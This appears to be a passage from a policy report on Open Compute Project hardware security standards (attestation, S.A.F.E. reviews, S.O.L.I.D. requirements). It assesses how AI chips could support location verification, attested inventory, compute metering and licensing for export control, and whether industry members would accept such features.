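| Device identity key | The device | Certifies the device's attestation key |
| Attestation key | The device; the owner can replace it | Signs reports |
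| Owner's certificate key (optional) | Device owner | Adds the owner's certificate to the device's identity |
| Update key | Whoever may update the device, on the owner's authority | Approves changes to critical settings |
| Firmware-signing key | Firmware signer | Signs firmware |

When a device changes hands, the old owner can send it back to the provisioner, reset it to its factory state or transfer it directly to the new owner. Once someone has installed an update key, only an authenticated transfer may change it. This protects an owner whose hardware is stolen, but an owner selling to a prohibited buyer would authorize the transfer. The document does not require anyone to tell the manufacturer about a sale.

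The device owner may also replace the provisioner's certificates with its own instead of keeping both, perhaps because the device has little storage. A device without the original certificates cannot be safely reset to its factory state in the field and must go back to the provisioner. A tracking scheme that relied on manufacturers' certificates would need either owners to keep those certificates or a separate registry of device identities.

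Palmer leaves the system's operator to decide who may request an attestation, whether to admit a device that cannot attest, what to do about certificates that expired in a warehouse, and how to respond to a failed check. A cloud company can make these decisions for its own servers. For a governance feature, the most contested questions would be who may request an attestation and what happens after a failed check, and OCP has no agreed answer to either.

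### Managing GPUs and accelerators

Cloud companies also want to manage every brand of accelerator in the same way. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues) sets out a common method in version 0.5, an early draft. Four of the six authors worked for Nvidia, and the others for Google and Microsoft. The method is meant to save buyers from writing new management software for each design, and suppliers from having to meet each buyer's separate demands.

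The server's management controller first reads a small memory chip on the accelerator card, which must list the manufacturer, model and serial number. It then uses SPDM to authenticate the accelerator and obtain its firmware measurements, the only step that would expose a counterfeit card. The controller can repeat this check at any time. A large board with several GPUs has its own controller, which handles these requests over a network connection.

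Once the controller has authenticated the accelerator, it can read temperature and power about once a second, install firmware and change some settings. Each card must accept a cap on its total power, and its management controller must support a reset. A low power cap would slow an accelerator, so these controls could limit computing if someone other than the operator held them. The draft gives them to the operator's controller and describes no access for anyone else. It uses only the types of key in OCP's attestation document.

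### Where the whole system comes together

OCP wrote few of the underlying standards itself. Each layer of the Dublin example depends on a different organization:

| Layer | Organization | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and firmware resilience | NIST, the US standards agency | Approved algorithms; guidelines on protecting, checking and recovering firmware |
| Device identity and measurement storage | TCG | DICE; the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many servers |
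| Messages between components | DMTF | SPDM for attestation; Redfish for server management |
| Root-of-trust code | CHIPS Alliance | Caliptra |
| Requirements for server components | OCP | Secure boot, attestation, accelerator management |

In *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware*, Lagar-Cavilla (2022) argues that OCP is "the only industry body where system architecture comes together". He worked for Google and represented the Security project on OCP's Incubation Committee, so he had reasons to promote OCP, but much of the evidence supports him. SPDM lets chipmakers leave out features that a cloud company needs, and OCP's documents remove many of those choices. Caliptra's specification also relies on OCP's rules for attestation and recovery.

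OCP can also change the other bodies' standards. Engineers from Google and AMD have written a specification that lets data center operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. According to CHIPS Alliance, it currently uses SPDM's support for custom messages, and OCP expects DMTF to add the function to SPDM 1.5. Companies could likewise try a location challenge as a custom message first, then take it to DMTF if enough of them used it.

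The claim is weaker for the system as a whole. Andersen and Edery's overview was supposed to explain how all the security documents fit together, but its section on establishing trust in a system is a list of tasks for the editors. The overview also leaves "remote platform attestation", in which a whole server proves its state to an outside system, to TPMs or similar methods, as beyond OCP's scope. In 2021, at least, OCP's requirements largely covered checks within a server, while a foreign government or regulator would need to check the server from outside.

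The documents also do not always match. Blocker and colleagues list only one type of signature for accelerators, which uses a 521-bit elliptic-curve key. Palmer's list does not include it, and Caliptra's conventional signatures use a 384-bit key. A chip that relied on Caliptra could therefore have failed to meet OCP's draft for accelerators. Blocker and colleagues planned to move this part of the draft into the Security project's attestation document, so later versions may have fixed the problem.

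OCP has also struggled to turn its security documents into a standard that buyers can easily recognize. In 2021 it planned bronze, silver and gold security badges. By 2022 it had dropped them because a single scale did not suit every product and, in Lagar-Cavilla's words, "Nobody wanted anything but gold." OCP instead required each new specification to include its own security section. OCP returned to a shared baseline in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a list of minimum security requirements for each type of device.

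## What do OCP's security reviews check?

OCP's security reviews look for flaws in a device's design and firmware that an attacker could use against the device's owner. Under the review program, S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), the manufacturer hires an approved outside laboratory, which reads the source code and reports what it finds. There is no passing grade, and the manufacturer decides whether to publish the results. These reviews suit a cloud company choosing hardware, but a government relying on a location check would need more, because the chip's owner might be the attacker.

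### From threat model to signed report

Before S.A.F.E. launched in October 2023, data center operators often commissioned their own audits. In its launch announcement, the Open Compute Project said that often only certain customers saw the results, and that auditors examined a device only once, so they missed flaws that later firmware updates introduced. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) points out that manufacturers also faced different and sometimes overlapping demands from their customers. Under S.A.F.E., manufacturers can pay for one review and show it to everyone.

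Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the manufacturer selects a laboratory, sometimes because a customer has asked for a review, and the two agree on what to examine. The laboratory then assesses the manufacturer's threat model, a document that describes the likely attackers, the interfaces they could reach, and the secrets and settings the device must protect. If the manufacturer doesn't have one, the laboratory writes it. The laboratory also compares the threat model with the Open Compute Project's list of common threats, which separates attackers who can only run software on a device from those who can touch it.

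Most of the review work is reading code by hand. The manufacturer also supplies schematics, internal design documents and access to its engineers, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* by Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) of NCC Group, an approved laboratory. IOActive, another approved laboratory, states on its sales page, *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, that OCP will require AI-assisted review from January 1, 2027.

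After the manufacturer has fixed what it can, the laboratory checks the fixes and writes two reports. The long report is confidential and explains each flaw in detail. The short-form report is a machine-readable file that the laboratory signs cryptographically. It lists the manufacturer and device, identifies the exact firmware version by its hash, and gives each vulnerability a brief summary and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

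The hash makes the short-form report useful for attestation. The cloud company with a tray in Dublin could check the firmware hash from its accelerator against the one in the short-form report to confirm that a laboratory had reviewed exactly that firmware. Andersen and Edery's overview left open where a trustworthy list of approved firmware would come from, and short-form reports would help with that problem. Bryankel reported that Intel would demonstrate attestation with short-form reports at OCP's 2023 summit.

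Every new firmware release has a new hash, and the framework requires a review of every production version. After the first assessment, the laboratory mainly examines what has changed. IOActive expects these later reviews to take 75 to 90 percent less code-review effort than the first.

### Code, internal boundaries and physical attacks

A review can have one of three scopes, each including the ones before it. The last column below shows what a review of each scope might find in a hypothetical location check.

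| Scope | What the laboratory examines | Possible flaw in a location check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware, start-up code and the interfaces that outsiders can reach | A malformed challenge lets an attacker run code on the chip |
| 2 | Boundaries between the device's internal parts | The main processor can make the root of trust sign a false reply |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | A brief voltage disturbance makes the chip skip the check, or its power use reveals the signing key |

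Scope 1 also includes an inventory of sensitive functions, so that customers can judge the risk and restrict the functions they don't want. The Open Compute Project's examples include remote updates, "command and control functionality" and unauthenticated interfaces. A license check or a remote shutdown command would presumably belong in this inventory. A cloud company could learn from a S.A.F.E. review that its accelerators contained such a function, if the manufacturer shared the long report.

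One device can have reviews at several scopes. In OCP's example, the root of trust in a CPU gets a Scope 3 review because it holds a long-term private key, while the cores that run applications get Scope 2. An accelerator with a "Scope 3 review" may therefore have had physical testing on only a small part of the chip. Kondziela and colleagues describe a recent physical test of one device's secure boot. The testers tried to bypass it by injecting faults into the device's main chip, and they soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

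### What "approved" means

OCP calls a device "S.A.F.E. approved" once the laboratory has submitted its report, even if the report lists unfixed vulnerabilities. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the manufacturer, which must be an OCP member, then gets a logo and a listing on OCP's Marketplace. Kondziela and colleagues explain that the review has no pass or fail result. The laboratory's main sanction is to refuse to issue a short-form report if the manufacturer has withheld too much information for a proper review.

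Companies advertise the reviews as if they were grades. In October 2025, Keysight, an approved laboratory, announced a "top-tier" S.A.F.E. evaluation and a "high rating" for a storage drive from SK hynix. The review was Scope 1, the narrowest available, and Keysight used some of its own criteria. Virtium (2026) describes a boot drive as "formally certified". Even James Kelly, an OCP Foundation vice president, calls the program a "badge and marketplace of conformance assurance" in his presentation *SNIA & OCP Driving Open Storage and Networking* (2025).

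A graded badge for location checks would probably have the same problem as the bronze, silver and gold badges that OCP abandoned, unless a government gave exporters some benefit for a silver badge.

The manufacturer controls what the public learns. It can withhold findings that need time to fix, usually for up to 90 days, by leaving them out of the short-form report or delaying the whole report. IOActive tells prospective clients that they may also choose never to publish. The only penalty is that they can't claim the S.A.F.E. endorsement. A device with no public report may therefore have had a bad review or none at all.

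### The published reports

Company announcements identify at least four published reports. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra in 2023 and found 26 vulnerabilities, even though Caliptra is a deliberately small design from four of the most capable companies in the industry. The project's engineers addressed the vulnerabilities before the report came out. According to Bryankel, SK hynix also published a report on a storage drive in 2023, and AMI (2025) links to two reports on its server firmware.

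| Product | Type | Date | Status of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Root of trust | 2023 | Published |
| SK hynix PE9010 | Storage drive | 2023 | Published |
| AMI Aptio Community Edition | Server start-up firmware | October 2024 | Published |
| AMI MegaRAC Community Edition | Management controller firmware | December 2024 | Published |
| SK hynix PEB110 | Storage drive | October 2025 | Laboratory announced S.A.F.E. recognition |
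| Virtium StorFly-HS | Boot drive | March 2026 | Manufacturer announced "certification" |
| AMD Instinct MI300X | AI accelerator | October 2023 | AMD "prototyped" publication |

The two later drives should also have public reports, because OCP makes publication a condition of endorsement. The true total is probably even higher, because manufacturers can upload a report without announcing it, and since October 2025 Microsoft has required S.A.F.E. audits for some of the firmware it signs.

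The MI300X is the only AI accelerator among them. Bryankel wrote that AMD was among the first companies "to prototype publishing a short-form audit" of that product line, which could describe either a finished report or a trial of the format. AMD and Intel supported S.A.F.E. at its launch, but OCP did not name Nvidia among the participants. No company appears to have announced a completed S.A.F.E. review of an AI accelerator since then.

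Accelerator makers accept outside testing when customers need it. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that Nvidia's H100 has a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Federal agencies generally have to use validated cryptography, so Nvidia had a commercial reason to get the certificate. The validation covers the cryptographic module and its security policy, but it is not a general search for flaws in the accelerator's firmware.

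### S.O.L.I.D. and its treatment of gaps

S.A.F.E. originally gave manufacturers a way to find flaws but no list of features a device should have. S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices) now supplies one. The text of version 1.0, by Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, contains 41 numbered requirements, of which 33 apply to every type of device. According to a companion page by Hummel (2026), accelerators must also meet those on system memory and roots of trust, which brings the total to 36. An accelerator outside a server must meet two more, on platforms. These are the most relevant to chip governance:

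| Identifier | Requirement |
|---|---|
| BP001 | An approved laboratory reviews the design and source code under S.A.F.E., and the short-form report "must be published" |
| FW001 | The manufacturer signs firmware with a post-quantum signature, and the device checks it before running the firmware |
| FW002 | A root of trust measures the firmware and reports the result over SPDM 1.5 or later |
| FW003 | The device will not run an older firmware version written over a newer one |
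| GEN004 | The product offers a way to decommission it securely and erase its secrets |
| ROT001 | The root of trust has protections against fault injection and side-channel analysis |
| PLAT001 | The platform has a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra |
| PLAT002 | Attacking the platform through the parts exposed in normal use takes special equipment and considerable time |

PLAT001's preference for Caliptra applies to a server such as Meta's Clemente tray, but not separately to the accelerators enclosed in it. FW002 still requires the accelerators to have a root of trust, which can be of any design.

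GEN004 could make chips harder to track. The secrets it covers include the device secret from which a chip derives its identity, so an owner could legitimately erase what an inspector would use to recognize the chip. If an accelerator stopped responding, Commerce could not tell whether the owner had retired it or sold it to a buyer in China. A tracking scheme would need either proof of decommissioning or accelerators that cannot compute once they lose their identity.

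OCP does not reject a device that misses a requirement, even though the word "must" appears throughout S.O.L.I.D. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, a page from another approved laboratory, explains that manufacturers declare their own compliance and the laboratory reviews the declarations. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting Keysight's review service, says that the laboratory documents whether a device with a gap is still secure, and why. Each buyer then makes its own decision. Hummel likewise says that a buyer may accept a vulnerability if the rest of its infrastructure reduces the risk.

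IOActive puts these gaps in the long report, which is private. A buyer with only the short-form report might therefore see every scored vulnerability without learning that the accelerator lacked rollback protection.

OCP may have renamed the list. IOActive calls it the "OCP S.A.F.E. Product Requirements" and describes it the way OCP described S.O.L.I.D., as security requirements by product type that reviewers now check. OCP does not appear to have announced a new name. The January text is titled only "Requirements", and Tetrel still uses S.O.L.I.D., so OCP may have made the list part of S.A.F.E. without much publicity.

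### What a government would need from a review

If the Commerce Department were willing to reduce its inspections in Dublin because the accelerators there can answer location challenges, it would first need someone to decide whether the location check is good enough. S.A.F.E. leaves that decision to each buyer. A cloud company can accept a known flaw and add other defenses around the device, but Commerce couldn't do so because it doesn't run the data hall.

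The Caliptra trademark audit comes closer to a pass-or-fail test. Laboratories including Tetrel and IOActive check how a chipmaker has built Caliptra into its product, and only implementations that meet the project's standard may use the name. But a chipmaker that fails the audit can still sell the chip with Caliptra's open-source design inside. The audit also covers the root of trust and how the chipmaker integrated it, while a location check might depend on network equipment and software elsewhere.

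FIPS 140-3 is a better model for a review's result, because an accredited laboratory does the testing and a government program decides whether to issue a certificate. The H100's certificate is at Level 2 of four, where the main physical requirement is that tampering leave visible evidence. Such evidence would help an inspector at the data center, but not an official checking the chip remotely.

Disclosure would also have to change, because Commerce would want the long report, the findings under embargo and any reviews the manufacturer chose not to publish. A manufacturer that could withhold reviews could commission several and submit only the most flattering. IOActive notes that manufacturers can already share embargoed findings with cloud customers under a nondisclosure agreement, and a regulator could receive them on similar terms.

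But publishing flaws in the location check could do harm. A server's owner wants to know about flaws that let outsiders attack it, and will usually install the fix. An owner who has diverted the server would welcome a flaw in the location check and leave it unfixed. FW003 does not help, because it prevents a return to old firmware but does not force anyone to install new firmware. The government would have good reason to keep such flaws secret until most chips had the fix, and perhaps to stop accepting answers from chips without it.

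The hardest change would be to treat the owner as the attacker. S.A.F.E. permits this in principle. The Open Compute Project's examples of attackers include some who can keep a device "under antagonistic conditions for an extended duration", which fits a smuggler with laboratory equipment fairly well. But the manufacturer and the reviewing laboratory negotiate the scope, and neither has much reason to include an attacker whom customers do not fear. S.O.L.I.D. is mostly about protecting owners and users. PLAT002, for example, covers attackers inside the data center who can reach a server's front panel.

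The scoring system would understate the danger too. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, an easily exploited flaw that gives an attacker full control of a device scores 9.8 if the attacker can reach it over the internet, but 6.8 if it requires physical access. The lower score makes sense for a cloud company that restricts who can touch its hardware, but the two flaws are about equally useful to an owner who already has the chip. For hardware findings in Scope 3, laboratories instead use JIL, a European method that rates how much time, expertise and equipment an attack takes. Commerce could use that rating to judge whether breaking a chip would cost more than a smuggler could earn from it.

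Even a strong JIL rating would not necessarily show that a chip can resist a smuggler. A spy who wants one company's data has to break one particular chip, perhaps without damaging it, whereas a smuggler with a thousand accelerators can ruin several while learning the technique. If the smuggler then extracts the signing keys from the rest, a cheap computer left behind in Dublin could answer location challenges on the chips' behalf. A review that adopted Caliptra's threat model, which excludes attacks on opened chip packages, would miss some of the methods the smuggler might use.

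### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Manufacturers choose and pay the S.A.F.E. laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to please them. IOActive promises on its sales page "a report you're proud to publish". Manufacturers also have more laboratories to choose from than they did at first, since Keysight, Tetrel and ivision have joined the original three, Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group.

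OCP has some protections against weak reviews. A technical advisory committee approves each laboratory, giving the most weight to sample reports, and puts newcomers on probation for a year. Later approvals last one to three years and do not renew automatically. OCP can suspend a laboratory at any time, for instance if the laboratory loses control of its signing key or endorses firmware that contains a built-in password. No company may control a laboratory that audits it. Laboratories also may not be affiliated with firms that sell vulnerabilities. This rule would be especially valuable for location checks, because smugglers would be likely to buy vulnerabilities in them.

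These rules protect buyers fairly well because large buyers help run the program. The Open Compute Project lists two people from Google and one from Microsoft as the program's contacts. Both companies buy devices in large numbers and suffer if a laboratory misses a flaw. But with a location check, they would be among the owners being checked, and they also design their own accelerators. They would have less reason to insist on a demanding review, and a government could not assume that their oversight served the government's interests.

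Commerce could deal with this without building a new system of laboratories. It could assign each review to a laboratory on OCP's approved list, set the scope itself and receive the long report directly, while the manufacturer continued to pay. Manufacturers might object to showing their source code to a laboratory they had not chosen. They would have a stronger objection if the government could read the code too, so the agreement would probably need to let the government see only the laboratory's findings.

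## What would a governance requirement add to the specifications?

OCP's documents already cover most of the cryptography a governance feature would need, but not servers outside the data center that can time a chip's replies, counters and switches the owner cannot defeat, or a rule about who may query the chip. Firmware could probably provide location verification and attested inventory on recent accelerators. Metering and licensing strong enough to resist a determined owner would probably need new silicon.

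### How timing limits a chip's distance

A location check combines attestation with a stopwatch. A landmark, meaning a server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and records the round-trip time *T* of the signed reply. If the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark cannot exceed

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in ordinary optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, because an owner could lease a radio link that carries signals at nearly the speed of light.

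A tray that replies to a landmark in Dublin within 1 millisecond must be no more than 150 km away. If someone had moved the tray to Shenzhen, the reply would take at least 65 milliseconds.

The measured time also includes the chip's processing time. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for only 6, and the true limit in fiber is 600 km. But the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure that nothing could sign faster. A smuggler who had copied the chip's key to a faster computer could sign almost instantly and respond from about 400 km farther away. The safe course is to subtract nothing, so every millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the limit in fiber.

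The route inside the server can add more delay than the signing. On a management bus running at 400 kilobits a second, a common speed, a conventional 96-byte signature takes about 2 milliseconds to leave the accelerator card. A post-quantum signature of 4,627 bytes, the size that Caliptra's newer versions produce, would take about 100 milliseconds and add some 10,000 km to the distance limit, making the check useless. Newer links are much faster. A specification could also keep the signature out of the timed exchange, as cryptographers have proposed since the 1990s. The chip and the landmark would first use signatures to authenticate each other and agree on a temporary secret. The chip would then send a short code computed from that secret as its timed reply.

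A fast reply proves that a chip is near the measuring point, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can always add delay. Precision therefore depends on having a measuring point close to the chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented GPUs. Using 168 measuring points around the world, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. The round trip to the nearest point took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km from that point. When they relied on 30 points that were farther away, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, and they could not rule out that a server in Sofia was in Reykjavik.

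### CSET's assessment of methods, costs and limits

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared timed pings with six alternatives: physical inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria, co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner. Satellite positioning is more precise than pings, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says pings are harder to fake.

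The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Those amounts are tiny beside Nvidia's revenue, but they exclude the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up each alert.

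CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspections to follow up on its leads, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Tech Times account relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Dublin from Shenzhen, but central Singapore is less than 20 miles from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. Pings also do not show who is renting the chip's computing power remotely.

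A chip can reply to a ping only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, pings would therefore not detect a diversion during shipping or storage. The only sign would be that the chip had never reported, which is also true of chips that honest buyers leave in warehouses.

Someone with physical access might extract the chip's key, so *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, this method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Alpay and Alpay use a similar fingerprint, based on how long different parts of the GPU take to reach its memory. But one of their full scans takes about 2.5 seconds, which is far too long to serve as the timed reply, so a smuggler could try to supply the fingerprint from one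 machine and the quick reply from another.

Cloud servers offer an older precedent. NIST's *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2015) describes a working demonstration in which an administrator stored a location tag in a server's security chip. The server reported the tag as part of its attestation, and the cloud software sent sensitive work only to servers with an approved tag. This shows that ordinary attestation can include location. However, the tag recorded only the location the administrator entered, and it would not have changed if someone had moved the server. The design suits a cloud company checking its own data halls, but an export authority would also need the timing.

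### Attested inventory

Nvidia already runs an attested inventory. According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program on each server to collect measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with approved values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service monitored more than 100,000 GPUs by late November. The service can list Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

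OCP could add a common report format, so that an auditor could use one tool to read an inventory of Nvidia, AMD and Google accelerators. Accelerators that already support attestation would need little or no new firmware for this. The auditor would have to supply the random challenge that each chip signs, since an owner who chose it could collect the signatures before selling the chips.

Even a perfect format would show only which chips had responded. To find missing chips, an auditor needs an independent list of the chips the owner should have. Avellar and Grunewald note that general US export rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, although data centers in one authorization program must keep them and report twice a year. All reports would also have to go to the same place; otherwise, two owners could take turns presenting the same chip.

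### Compute metering

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers adapting these counters the cheapest but weakest way to do metering. Engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A root of trust such as Caliptra could sign a reading, but the signature would prove only that the accelerator's firmware had reported that number. Ansari judges that metering still requires research and development.

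The most detailed proposal for stronger metering is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that can monitor all data going in and out. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

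A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), explains how such devices could count the operations used to train a model on many chips. Adding up the chips' totals would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000. Each device would instead keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the whole list with its data. The recipient would compare that list with its own and keep the higher count for each chip, so A's list would show 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

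A developer could still get around a limit by stopping just below it, saving the partly trained model and reloading it as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back large amounts of unexplained data for about three months. A developer limited to 10²⁶ operations per run would then need around two and a half years to reach 10²⁷.

### Licensing

A license check would need the existing protections for firmware, plus a clock or usage meter that the owner cannot reset and a way to stop the chip from computing. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers might be able to add a simple version to existing accelerators through firmware that needs periodic authorization. But they warn that a well-timed voltage disturbance could make the chip run firmware that lacks the license check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the H100's protection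 against old firmware is probably too weak, so new chips could be necessary.

The circuitry added to a chip can be small. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters 10,000 license checks across a chip, each controlling some logic that the chip needs. Each check would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the number in an H100. The obstacle is the time needed to design, test and manufacture a new chip.

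| Feature | Existing building block | What is missing | Firmware or new silicon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Device identity, signed replies to challenges | Fast timed reply, landmarks, a record of where each chip belongs | Firmware on chips with a protected key; new silicon against owners who can extract keys |
| Attested inventory | Device identity, signed firmware measurements | Common report format, independent list of chips | Firmware; many recent chips already have the main functions |
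| Compute metering | Performance counters, signed reports | Counters the owner cannot falsify, a way to combine counts across chips | Firmware for cooperative owners; new silicon for others |
| Licensing | Secure boot, protection against old firmware | Reliable clock or meter, a switch the owner cannot bypass, an outside party's key | Firmware for a weak version; new silicon for a strong one |

### Three sample clauses

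The following clauses are illustrations of what OCP's members might write for location verification.

| Subject | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Timing | The accelerator must reply to a location challenge within 0.5 milliseconds of receiving it. The reply must depend on a secret that no other device in the server holds. |
| Access | The accelerator must answer every verifier on its verifier list. The owner must be able to read the list but must not be able to remove an entry. |
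| Transfer | The accelerator must keep its manufacturer's identity certificate through every reset and change of owner, and must report each change of owner to the verifier. |

The timing clause is the strongest of these. A laboratory could test it on a bench with a clock, and half a millisecond of processing adds only 50 km to the distance limit for a signal in fiber. The clause also requires an answer from the accelerator, not just the server. A root of trust on the server board can prove which board is replying and what firmware it runs, but it can authenticate the accelerator only by passing on an answer the accelerator has signed. If the clause accepted the board's answer alone, a smuggler could leave the board in Dublin, ship the GPU modules to Shenzhen, and pass every check.

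An accelerator that is never connected to a landmark would still comply with the timing clause. OCP can specify how a product responds to a challenge, but a contract or a law would have to require the owner to let the challenge through its firewall.

The access clause conflicts with OCP's rule that customers must be able to take complete control of their devices. Its defenders could reply that a listed verifier may only send a challenge and cannot change the firmware. But a buyer in Brazil might not want an accelerator that permanently lists the US Commerce Department as a verifier, and other governments might demand to be listed too. The clause would be better if it said only, "The accelerator must answer any valid location challenge." The chip would then hold no outsider's key, and the owner would decide which challenges to let through. Commerce could treat a persistent failure to respond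 as a reason to inspect.

Someone other than OCP would still have to choose the verifier. Nvidia could verify its own chips, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it is developing location checks that use its own servers, but it would then be policing its own customers. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by Commerce's export-control bureau run the landmarks. That operator would need certificates from every chipmaker whose products it checked, and a shared OCP format would make this much easier.

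Control of the firmware keys matters as much as control of the landmarks, because whoever signs the firmware can remove the location check. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several parties to approve each update, with higher thresholds for larger changes. An OCP specification could require, for instance, signatures from both the manufacturer and an independent body. This would prevent a manufacturer under commercial pressure from removing the check on its own, but it could delay an urgent security fix.

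A chip can meet only half of the transfer clause. It can detect a new owner's key, but if the seller hands over its keys with the hardware, nothing inside the chip changes. Someone would have to record that sale in a registry outside the chip. CSET proposes making one organization responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several sales. Avellar and Grunewald write that under current law, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. Foreign resellers remain liable, but US officials may need another government's help to see their records.

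An accelerator could keep its identity certificate, but this conflicts with OCP's provisions for replacing certificates and erasing secrets. An exception for accelerators that never compute again would amount to a small version of licensing, and it would also need a switch that the owner cannot bypass.

### New products and chips already in use

An approved specification would affect only products that manufacturers chose to build to it. For features that need new silicon, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work, and OCP would first need time to agree on the text.

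Firmware could arrive much sooner. Avellar and Grunewald list timed pings among the methods possible within about a year, and note that developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a range of two to four years. The shorter estimate looks more realistic for Nvidia's newest chips now that Fleet Intelligence can attest them.

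Manufacturers could also release firmware updates for accelerators already in data centers, but owners would have to install them. Honest owners might do so in return for easier export approvals. Chips already smuggled into China would be the last to be updated. For future chips, Petrie and colleagues propose that the added processor block the chip unless it receives an update every few months, but chips already in use don't have this processor.

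### Whether OCP has taken up the subject

OCP has no known workstream or proposal on any of the four features, but outside researchers have considered hardware that its members specify or use.

Petrie and Aarne assess the Datacenter Secure Control Module, an OCP design that puts a server's management controller and security functions on a replaceable card. An operator could swap in a governance version without replacing the motherboard, and changing the card would probably not slow the accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 racks use a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. However, the AI chips' main data does not pass through the card, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. This would be a serious weakness for metering but would matter less for location checks, where the card could relay messages that the accelerator signs.

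They see more promise in the network card, which carries the traffic between servers and could observe or block it. OCP's network card specification, OCP NIC 3.0, is widely used, but not all the specialized cards in AI clusters follow it. Hyperscalers have built their own systems around these cards, and replacing them would be costly.

According to Ansari, the FlexHEG researchers recommend basing the added processor on an open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra or the similar OpenTitan. An open design would help because governments that distrust one another could each inspect it. Petrie and Aarne would like the added processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell GPU. Caliptra is far too small for that, but it could hold the keys and sign the results while a larger processor did the checking.

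## Would OCP's members agree to it?

OCP's members would probably accept a location check that each owner could switch off, and refuse one that owners had to answer for a government's benefit. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips already, and Nvidia gives customers software that can estimate where a chip is. But the industry has publicly opposed a legal requirement to track chips. That opposition would matter less if Congress passed the Chip Security Act, because members would then have to pay for some form of tracking anyway.

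### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main US trade association, opposes the Chip Security Act. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 3, 2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing them into law could damage foreign trust in American chips.

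Nvidia belongs to the association but may have taken a different position in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in his talks with Nvidia, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it.

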